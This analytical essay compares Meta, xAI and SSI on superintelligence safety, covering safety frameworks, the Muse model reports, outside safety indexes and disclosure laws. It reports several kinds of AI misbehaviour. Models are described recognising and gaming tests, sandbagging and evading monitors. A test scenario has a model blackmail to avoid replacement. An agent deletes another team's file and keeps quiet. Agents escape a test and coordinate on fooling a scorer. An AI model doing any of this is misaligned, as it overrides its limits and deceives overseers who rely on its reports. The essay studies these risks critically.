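If two billion people had a personal superintelligence and one in a million of them wanted to kill as many others as possible, that would be 2,000 people. Zuckerberg accepts that agents need "legal and safety boundaries", but he relies mainly on defenders having more computing power than attackers.

This could work in computer security, where defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them first. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day", agreed with him that shared access to open AI matters for protecting things like voting systems. But Lane said that only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's AI.

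Biological threats are harder to address than software flaws because nobody can update immune systems the way a software company can patch a billion phones overnight. Zuckerberg argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and he says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear.

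Incompetence may explain much of the record. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but nobody died because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. The cult had money, laboratories and the will to kill, but it lacked expertise. Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor "with a PhD in every subject", which could supply that expertise. Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would deal with a harm such as an engineered pandemic, where even the first case could be catastrophic.

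### AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the most difficult case for the theory, which is that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined, even with a small fraction of the world's computers. His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power that they can devote the significant majority to people's own goals and still keep up in self-improvement with the rest.

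His own figure makes this look difficult. Let *s* be the share of computing power that goes to the self-improving AI, and *e* the number of times more intelligence it gets from the same hardware. The share of all intelligence that works for people is then:

(1 − s) / (1 − s + e·s)

If the self-improving AI uses 10% of the hardware and is no more efficient than the rest, people have 90% of the intelligence. If it becomes 100 times as efficient, their share drops to about 8%. They would then have a majority only if it ran on less than 1% of the hardware.

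People would keep their 90% if the AI passed on its discoveries to everyone's assistants. It would do that only if its goals led it to or someone could make it, and Zuckerberg writes that such an AI is "by definition" advancing goals of its own. The balance of power, which was supposed to remove the need to trust any one system, would therefore depend on trusting the most powerful one.

Zuckerberg says labs should watch a self-improving AI carefully and adjust if there is any sign of harmful behaviour. He also says letting an AI direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself" as long as the balance favours people. Wang sounded more worried in his November warning about unlimited self-improvement.

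Others at Meta may want to go more slowly than Zuckerberg, who warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. In July 2026, Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was one of more than 1,100 AI company employees who asked the US government to develop a framework for slowing the technology down, according to Platformer.

### Whom the assistant works for

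Meta makes most of its money from advertisers, who pay it to influence what people buy. PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, found that Zuckerberg used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in the essay and never mentioned advertising, which brings in $59.36 billion a quarter. An assistant from such a company could end up favoring its advertisers' products. Even if the running shoes it recommends fit well, a user cannot tell whether it passed over a better pair because the maker had not bought advertising.

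Subscriptions would weaken this temptation, and KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* describes the Muse agent as a possible source of subscription revenue. But subscriptions also give more to people who pay. Meta is giving Muse Wonder to subscribers first, and plans to use it to develop specialised models for everybody else. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, and an auction for those who want extra computing power. In the lawsuit, the richer side could then buy far more computing power for its lawyer.

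The assistant also needs to know a great deal about its user. Fortune (2026) calls the plan a hard sell for an advertising company and notes that the service behind Meta's glasses can reportedly gather "continuous audio" and take photos "every few seconds". It also mentions that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what the agent knows. This would be a real protection if Meta builds it, but an assistant can give slanted advice without sharing what it has learned.

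Meta has already found that it cannot always give people what they want. It used to let teenagers talk to its AI characters, which are chatbots with personalities. Under pressure, it introduced parental controls, and in January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to the characters altogether, Fortune reports. It probably had good reason to override the wishes of teenagers who wanted to keep talking to them. But because Meta has to decide when its products should override a user's wishes, it will be choosing some values for everybody, even if it chooses fewer than its rivals do.

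Zuckerberg says he does not want to make such decisions alone. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. Meta has been more definite than SSI about who decides. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

### From Llama to Muse

People would depend on Meta much less if they could run the assistant themselves. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* supports spreading AI widely but objects that "access is not power" and that an agent from a giant platform does not give its user control over AI. A model with open weights gives users more control, because anyone with suitable hardware can download it, change it and keep using it regardless of what its developer does later.

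Meta was once the best-known American champion of open models. It released the weights of its Llama models, though under its own restrictive licences. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read that line in the 2025 letter as a sign that Meta might soon retreat from openness. The new lab at first kept its Muse models closed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes this to Meta's effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

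Meta changed direction again in August 2026. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights and five days later promised an open version, according to Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. That same day it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, considers its standard licence a step up from the "janky" Llama ones. The open version of Muse Spark followed on 15 October. It is much larger than Muse Glimmer, with 816 billion parameters, and has limits on commercial use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for the home, though running it takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

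Zuckerberg argues that openness stops a few companies from controlling AI, lets more people find and fix security flaws, and matters for competition with China, whose open models have been getting close to the American frontier (Fortune, 2026). None of these reasons was new in August 2026. On the timing, he wrote only that Meta could resume because its new lab was "up and running".

In 2025 he had cited the risks of superintelligence as the reason to be careful, and Meta's models have become more capable since then. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says it met the company's own thresholds for release. But commercial explanations fit the timing better. Constellation Research points to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that want control over their models. Patience sees a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it does not control.

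Open weights also make it harder to respond to problems found after release. Meta can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies from other people's computers, and those people can train the safeguards away. If a dangerous flaw turned up in Muse Spark Open, Meta could publish a warning and a better model, but people who wanted to exploit the flaw could keep using the original.

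Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. Meta launched its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, through its own paid services three days before it released Muse Spark Open. Meta held back a Muse model for months, which may well have been wise but was dangerous by Zuckerberg's theory.

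## Meta's safety frameworks and its reports on the Muse models

Zuckerberg has written at length about who should have superintelligence, but very little about when a model would be too dangerous to release. Meta addresses the second question in a safety framework and in reports on its Muse models. These are far more specific than anything SSI has published, and Meta still gives example pass marks, which xAI no longer does. But they cover models that exist now, and outside testers found that the first Muse model was unusually good at recognising when it was being tested.

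### Working back from a catastrophe

Meta (2025) published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025. Meta started with disasters and worked backwards, whereas some developers start with an ability, such as knowledge of virology, and decide how much is too much. It chose six disasters, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Each had to have a plausible cause, do devastating harm, be impossible with existing tools, and be either immediate or irreparable.

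For each disaster, Meta described one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward it, and listed the abilities a model would need to make them happen. It then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta used the answer to place the model in one of three classes.

| Risk | What Meta finds | What Meta does |
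|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help with any scenario | Releases it |
| High | The model gives significant help but does not enable a scenario | Keeps it in-house and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stops developing it |

One of the six disasters is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. One scenario that could lead to it is a small group becoming able to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack suggests that a lack of skill can keep such a group from succeeding.

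Meta would first test whether the model had the relevant knowledge. If it did, Meta could run an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless version of the work with the model and others without it. Under Meta's definition, the second group can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. The table gives invented results for groups of 40.

| Succeed without the new model | Succeed with it | Likely class |
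|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Moderate |
| 2 | 20 | High |
| 0 | 36 | Critical, unless safeguards work |
| 19, with help from a rival's model | 20 | Moderate |

The classes are only likely ones because Meta set no figures. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not good enough to support figures, so senior staff would decide after hearing from experts.

### The trouble with "uniquely"

The new model in the last row helps beginners as much as the one in the second row, but Meta could release it because a rival had already released something similar. This makes some sense, since holding back a model prevents little if an attacker can use another that is just as good. Meta also argued that an ability alone does not make a model dangerous, and that judging models by what they would enable avoids "unduly hindering innovation". A rule against models that know microbiology, for example, would also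 deny medical students a good tutor.

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy commended Meta for keeping its promise to publish a framework, but objected that the word "uniquely" was unclear and narrowed the thresholds. It also criticised the framework for covering only misuse by people, not what AI agents might do.

The objection to "uniquely" is serious. If Meta and a rival released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either, so neither model would be essential and neither company would have crossed its threshold. Small steps cause a similar problem. Suppose each new model lets three more of 40 inexperienced volunteers succeed than the models already on sale. Staff might never consider an increase of three significant, but after six releases, 20 volunteers would succeed instead of two.

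Meta could also reclassify a model that reached the critical class. It would pause development and look for other barriers to the disaster. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario, and the model could move down to high. This is reasonable if the barrier is real, but it also lets a company that wants to continue development change the test after its model has failed.

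### The 2026 framework

In April 2026, Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous". The main question is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means being a material factor in it. A disaster now counts as new if people could not cause it without general-purpose AI, so the availability of a rival's chatbot is no longer a reason to treat Meta's as harmless. These changes are incomplete, because volunteers in the comparison group of an uplift study may still use existing AI models, and part of the definition of critical risk still includes the phrase "uniquely enable".

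Meta softened the consequences at the same time, changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, since the first version also let Meta resume work once it had reduced the risk. But a team may now assume it can continue developing a model, when before it had to argue for continuing.

The largest addition is loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI that could have a significant impact, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta chose two safeguards that would have to fail before many of the possible disasters could happen: the ability to judge a model before release and the ability to monitor it afterwards. It did not try to list the disasters themselves. Judging a model before release could fail if AI development moved faster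 than testing, or if models behaved differently in tests and in use. Monitoring could fail if an AI disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

Meta checks for these dangers in two stages. It first looks for basic abilities, such as reliably finishing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or doing a second, conflicting task alongside the main one. If a model has any of them, Meta runs harder tests of whether it can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta, and whether it can recognise a test, adapt its behaviour and escape detection. If Meta cannot rule out the second of these abilities with reasonable confidence, it treats the model as having it, which sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company.

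Meta's example pass marks are lenient. A model with the basic abilities should score at least 40% for honesty on MASK, the test of lying under pressure that xAI used. This allows it to lie on up to 60% of the questions, which is looser than xAI's old limit. It should also score at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which tests, for instance, whether a model will use blackmail to stop its company from replacing it. For biology, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when people use common tricks to get around its safeguards.

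As Meta's chief AI officer, Wang oversees these decisions with the help of a director of alignment and risk. He therefore has the final say on whether the models are safe enough, while also being under pressure to deliver them. The board approval that Zuckerberg later promised would reduce this conflict of interest if the directors were willing to overrule him.

### The Muse results

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from 28 April 2026, runs to more than 150 pages. Meta found that Muse Spark substantially outperformed human experts on biological knowledge and on working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. Meta could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the risk without safeguards as high.

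Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to deter persistent misuse and spot suspicious patterns in users' requests over time. With these safeguards in place, it lowered its rating to "moderate or lower" and went ahead. It had rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower from the start.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed on 9 July and compares the two versions. All the figures are percentages.

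| What the test measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology lab problems solved (VCT) | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| Dangerous biology requests refused (BioTIER) | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7 | 1.1 |
| Prompt injections that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 11.9 | 0.7 |
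| Awareness of its own situation (GDM Situational Awareness) | 29.3 | 55.1 |

Muse Spark's refusals were far better than the framework's example requires, but its score of 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment was only just within Meta's limit of 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the same test. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta chose the limit before it knew Muse Spark's score. In its defence, Meta noted that the test was not yet relevant to its assistant, Meta AI, which could not at the time act on its own in the ways the test simulates.

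Muse Spark also did poorly on a test of whether a model reveals personal details about its user only where appropriate, which matters for a personal assistant. Over repeated tries, it disclosed 78.3% of the details in at least one inappropriate setting. Claude did slightly worse, but GPT-5.4 disclosed only 5.1%.

Meta also built a version of Muse Spark that has several agents work on a problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives this version the same risk ratings as the original.

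By July, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. It was also opening Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could build their own agents with the model. Meta therefore adapted its biological safeguards to that use and added safeguards against hacking. It again rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower.

A month later, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test because the testing firm, Irregular, had set the test up wrongly, according to ThreatCluster's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Since the mistake was human, the incident is poor evidence that the model was trying to escape, but it is better evidence of the model's abilities. In July the model had scored only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench and 0.8% on ExploitGym, two difficult hacking tests, but a company with ordinary defences may be a much easier target.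 Meta's 2025 scenario for an attack on a corporate network covered only fully patched systems. The 2026 version covers systems with typical security, which now looks like the right choice.

Meta released its most capable models in October with a model card but no full safety report. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and again judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date", but customers had to take that claim on trust. It promised a full report with more safety tests "soon". Under its framework, Meta is supposed to publish such a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is vague enough to allow the delay. The launch was still better than Grok 4's, which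 had no model card.

Muse Wonder also makes the loss-of-control tests more important. Meta trained it to keep going when it meets an obstacle, trying other approaches and "working through blockers". People want this persistence from an assistant disputing an insurance claim. But a monitor or a missing permission is also an obstacle, and the model must learn to respect those while getting around the others. Meta says Muse Wonder checks with its user before important actions, which would help if it reliably identifies which actions are important.

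Refusals and monitoring protect the public only while Meta runs the model. Removing the safeguards from Meta's small open model, Muse Glimmer 30B, should do little harm, because its model card rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark, by contrast, was high-risk without its safeguards. Meta's April assessment of Muse Spark left out attackers who retrain the model, because users did not have the weights. That assessment therefore cannot support the later release of Muse Spark Open. Meta's framework rightly requires the company to consider such attackers before an open release.

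### A model that recognises tests

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before its launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often called Apollo's scenarios "alignment traps", and its stated reason for being honest was that it was in a test.

Meta found that Muse Spark said it suspected it was being tested in 19.8% of samples on public tests, compared with 2.0% on Meta's internal ones. A model may have read about public tests in its training data, so this difference is a good argument for keeping tests private. Meta found evidence that suspecting a test had changed the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch.

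Those percentages count only the suspicions that Muse Spark put into words. How much damage the silent ones could do depends on how common they are. Let *r* be the rate at which a model acts harmfully when it does not recognise a test, and *p* the share of test scenarios that it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises one, the rate that testers measure is

m = (1 − p) · r

so the rate in real use could be as high as m / (1 − p). Muse Spark 1.1 acted harmfully in 1.1% of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios. The table gives the rate in use that this would imply.

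| Share of scenarios recognised | Possible rate of harm in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 98% | 55% |

A good score is almost useless as evidence of safe behaviour if the model often recognises that it is being tested, though occasional recognition matters little. If Muse Spark 1.1 were as inclined to act harmfully as its predecessor, it would have to recognise almost 98% of the scenarios to score 1.1%. That would be difficult, and recognition does not always produce good behaviour, since the first Muse Spark often acted harmfully on this test despite being good at spotting tests. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, but some could come from recognising the test, because the test is public and the newer model's situational awareness score nearly doubled.

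Evaluation awareness casts the most doubt on good scores for honesty and restraint, the results that would matter most for a superintelligence. Bad scores still count, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better when it thinks it is unobserved. A separate filter that blocks requests for nerve-gas instructions also works regardless of what the model believes.

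A model may do badly on tests of dangerous abilities on purpose so that its developer will release it, which researchers call sandbagging. Meta did not find sufficient evidence that Muse Spark did this unprompted, and the model almost never mentioned being tested during those evaluations. But a model good enough at hiding its abilities would also hide them from a test for sandbagging. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out. Researchers would need other evidence, such as a way to read a model's intentions from its internal activity.

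### The distance to superintelligence

Meta opens its 2026 framework by repeating Zuckerberg's promise, from his July 2025 letter, to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. None of the framework's thresholds is specifically about superintelligence. The closest one covers AI that speeds up AI research. Meta would consider progress substantially faster if, in several fields, models mastered new benchmarks within six months of their release, and did so at least twice in 18 months.

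A superintelligence would presumably cross that threshold. It would probably also count as a critical risk, a class that now includes new dangers whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot "adequately characterize or bound with current methods". Meta could then continue only if it reduced the risk to "acceptable levels". Meta plans to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, but it has not said what one would have to prove about a system smarter than the people checking it.

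Meta has also set no thresholds for some of the most relevant dangers. An AI might copy itself to computers outside the company, acquire money and computing power, or become so deeply involved in an organisation that people can no longer overrule it. Meta lists these as emerging risks that need more research before it can measure them. It is honest about this gap, and nobody else has good tests either, but Meta is building more capable models in the meantime.

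The tests also examine one model at a time, while Zuckerberg's argument for safety is about a balance between billions of assistants. The Muse reports don't measure what share of the world's AI works for ordinary people, or whether copies of Muse with rival owners would keep one another in check. If assistants that obeyed their users put a thousand people in one town out of work, that would not count as a catastrophe under the framework, because the harm would be gradual and governments could remedy some of it. Meta says it handles such harms through other processes.

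## How outside assessors and disclosure laws judge the three companies

xAI and Meta wrote their own safety rules, chose most of their own tests and decided for themselves whether the results were good enough. Outsiders can grade what the companies publish, and they can test the models that the companies sell. Neither method works on SSI, which has published almost nothing and sells nothing. The new American disclosure laws largely miss it too.

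### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode.

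The institute's staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent every company a questionnaire. Meta answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
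|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh. Both got a D in that edition, which *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. xAI now has an overall F, narrowly missing the 0.7 needed for a D-. It again got an F for existential safety, a grade The Independent reported that Meta also received in the previous edition.

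Existential safety is the area closest to the promises of safe superintelligence. The institute looks for a plan for how a company would detect a misaligned system and keep it from escaping, when the company would stop development, and how it would prevent insiders from using a superintelligence to seize power. It found no such plan at xAI or Meta, but noted that Meta had started to engage with the subject by adding loss of control to its framework.

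It found no explicit strategy for ensuring control or alignment at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind either. Those three did better because they publish more safety research and do more to support outside researchers. None of the nine companies had published a figure for how likely its alignment or control methods were to fail. xAI, Meta and SSI are following industry custom when they don't say how much safety is enough.

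The panel's comments on xAI are harsher than its grades. Reviewers criticised Grok's sexual images of real people, including minors, and found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, such as the absence of data on whether its models can do AI research. They also noted that xAI had not said who decides whether a model is safe to release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Meta lost marks over children's safety, where a jury had found against it for $375 million, and for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage staff from speaking up. One reviewer complained that the board had no power over releases. Two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Zuckerberg promised to give the board some power over them.

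The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

### What the grades reward

A company can improve its grade by publishing more. If xAI raised its information-sharing grade from a D to an A by disclosing everything the indicators cover, its overall score would rise by about half a point, enough to turn its F into a D without any change to Grok. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs and are more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

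The Future of Life Institute accepts much of this, saying that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true. Still, it seems right that publishing should count for something, because a promise of safety is worth more if outsiders can check it. The institute gives no argument for making it a sixth of the total, which may be too much or too little.

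The views of the people who run and grade the index can also affect a company's score. The institute organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, which Russell signed. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about the ban. One reviewer wrote that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", and one considered even alignment inadequate for that role. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

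I doubt that bias explains xAI's position, though. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter asking labs to pause training their largest models, and xAI still failed. Anthropic came first even though several reviewers accused it of racing towards AI that improves itself.

The evidence also goes out of date. The grading sheets for safety frameworks list xAI's August 2025 document as current, although xAI replaced it in December. The mistake may not have hurt xAI much, because the newer version kept the same pass marks. But xAI deleted those marks four weeks after the evidence closed, and Zuckerberg's long essay on the balance of power came out in August, also too late to be graded. The institute asks companies how they would prevent extreme concentrations of power, so the next panel should be able to grade the essay.

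SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only companies' safety frameworks, based on how well each company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta and xAI have both rewritten their frameworks since then. The Future of Life Institute has its own panel do the scoring but uses SaferAI's indicators, so the two sets of ratings are not fully independent and would share any important gaps in those indicators.

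### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating means tampering with whatever scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report doing so.

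Twenty models attempted each of 25 such scenarios several times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, at 62.8%. The four models with open weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

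The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the leading models could easily change. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

Grok's result fits badly with xAI's own honesty figures. Grok 4.6 lied only 1.9% of the time on xAI's modified version of MASK, a test of lying under pressure, but its successor, released a month later, cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Both results can be right, because MASK checks whether a model contradicts its beliefs, and an agent that deletes another team's file and keeps quiet has not done that. But a customer who relied on the honesty score would have expected a more trustworthy agent. Musk says reality is the best verifier, but in these scenarios Grok often passed the check without doing the job.

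Faisal gives no score for any of Meta's models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says Muse Spark has "little propensity for reward hacking", the technical name for this kind of cheating, but this is Meta's judgement of its own model. Whether a model cheats matters more for Muse Wonder, which Meta trained to keep trying when something blocks its way.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places. Outsiders cannot rerun the benchmark because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not leak into training data. However, it publishes the results for every model and environment. Its rankings do not always favour OpenAI, since Google's newest models were among the strongest at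 resisting prompt injections.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks has about a one-in-three chance of cheating at least once in 50 tasks, if the tasks are independent. The best-known real case also involved OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, many about how to fool the automatic scorer.

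### No grade for SSI

The Future of Life Institute chooses which companies to assess mainly by how well their released models rank in users' votes on Arena. SSI does not qualify because it has never released a model. Gray Swan has to run a model to test it, so it cannot test SSI either.

Twelve of the index's 37 indicators, those on safety frameworks, existential safety and governance, do not require a released model. The institute also kept DeepSeek in the index after its models had dropped out of the top ten, because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research", a description that fits SSI at least as well. SSI has no safety framework and no published research, so a panel that graded it on those would have to fail it.

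Whether SSI's silence is worse than a weak document like xAI's depends partly on who reads the document, because a weak framework can reassure people who never look at the details. xAI could say that Grok 4 had met its limit for dishonesty, and people might be reassured if they didn't know the limit was 50%. SSI has not misled anyone with a lenient test. It could also argue that any thresholds it published now would be guesses, and that its staff might then work towards the wrong ones.

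Weak documents can get better because people can see what is wrong with them. Stein-Perlman could criticise xAI's choice of test, readers could see when Grok Code Fast 1 failed it, and the panel could point out that nobody at xAI had clear authority to act on a failure. Nobody can do this for SSI, which has published no comparable document. A weak document therefore seems slightly better than silence. The panel apparently saw little difference, since it gave xAI's framework a D and gave a D- to two Chinese companies that had no framework.

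SSI has also made a stronger promise than xAI or Meta, which makes its silence harder to excuse.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or have started a run meant to use that many. A developer counts as large and has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. Meta and xAI are both well above that revenue threshold.

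A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, an amount Meta earns from advertising in a little over two minutes.

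SB 53 lets large developers choose their own safety thresholds, but requires them to describe those thresholds and makes it an offence to break their own rules. This gives companies a reason to be vague, since a numerical limit is much easier to break than a promise to judge whether a risk is acceptable. xAI removed its numerical pass marks six months after the law took effect. Removing them would have reduced its legal risk, but the timing doesn't prove that the law was the reason.

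SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could apply to a company that claimed a model had passed a test when it had failed. It is much less likely to apply to Musk's claim that rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI, because he appears to believe it and nobody can yet show that such a vague claim is false.

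New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Until then, the companies will mostly decide for themselves whether they have followed their frameworks.

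The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including their reasons for going ahead with it, and keep their records for at least ten years. They must also explain how and why they change their safety frameworks.

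xAI signed only the safety chapter, in July 2025, and objected to the rest of the code, especially its copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it that month, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in some other way. SSI was not among the first signatories. Signing has turned out to be a poor guide to practice, since the company that accepted the safety chapter now has an F in the index and the one that refused it has a D+.

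### Which duties reach SSI

SSI has an office in Palo Alto, so California's SB 53 could apply to it, depending on how much computation it uses. SSI is not a large developer under the law, because it has no product and presumably almost no revenue, and money from investors does not count as revenue.

SSI has not published that figure, but its new hardware could quickly take it past the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If it spent $5 billion, the reported size of Nvidia's investment, on chips that cost $50,000 each with their servers and networking, it would have 100,000 chips. If each did 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁶ in about 13 days. SSI may not need a run that large, or may divide the chips among many experiments. But if it scales up its research as it says it will, it could well become a frontier developer under the law.

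| Duty under SB 53 | Meta and xAI | SSI, once it starts a run above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes, including risk assessments | Yes, but only basic facts |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
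| Pay fines for violations | Yes, up to $1 million each | No |

The incident rule could matter to SSI even if it never releases anything. SSI would have to report critical incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The ban on misleading statements would also cover SSI's claim that safety always remains ahead. However, a prosecutor would first have to establish what "ahead" means, and the law sets no fine for a developer of SSI's size.

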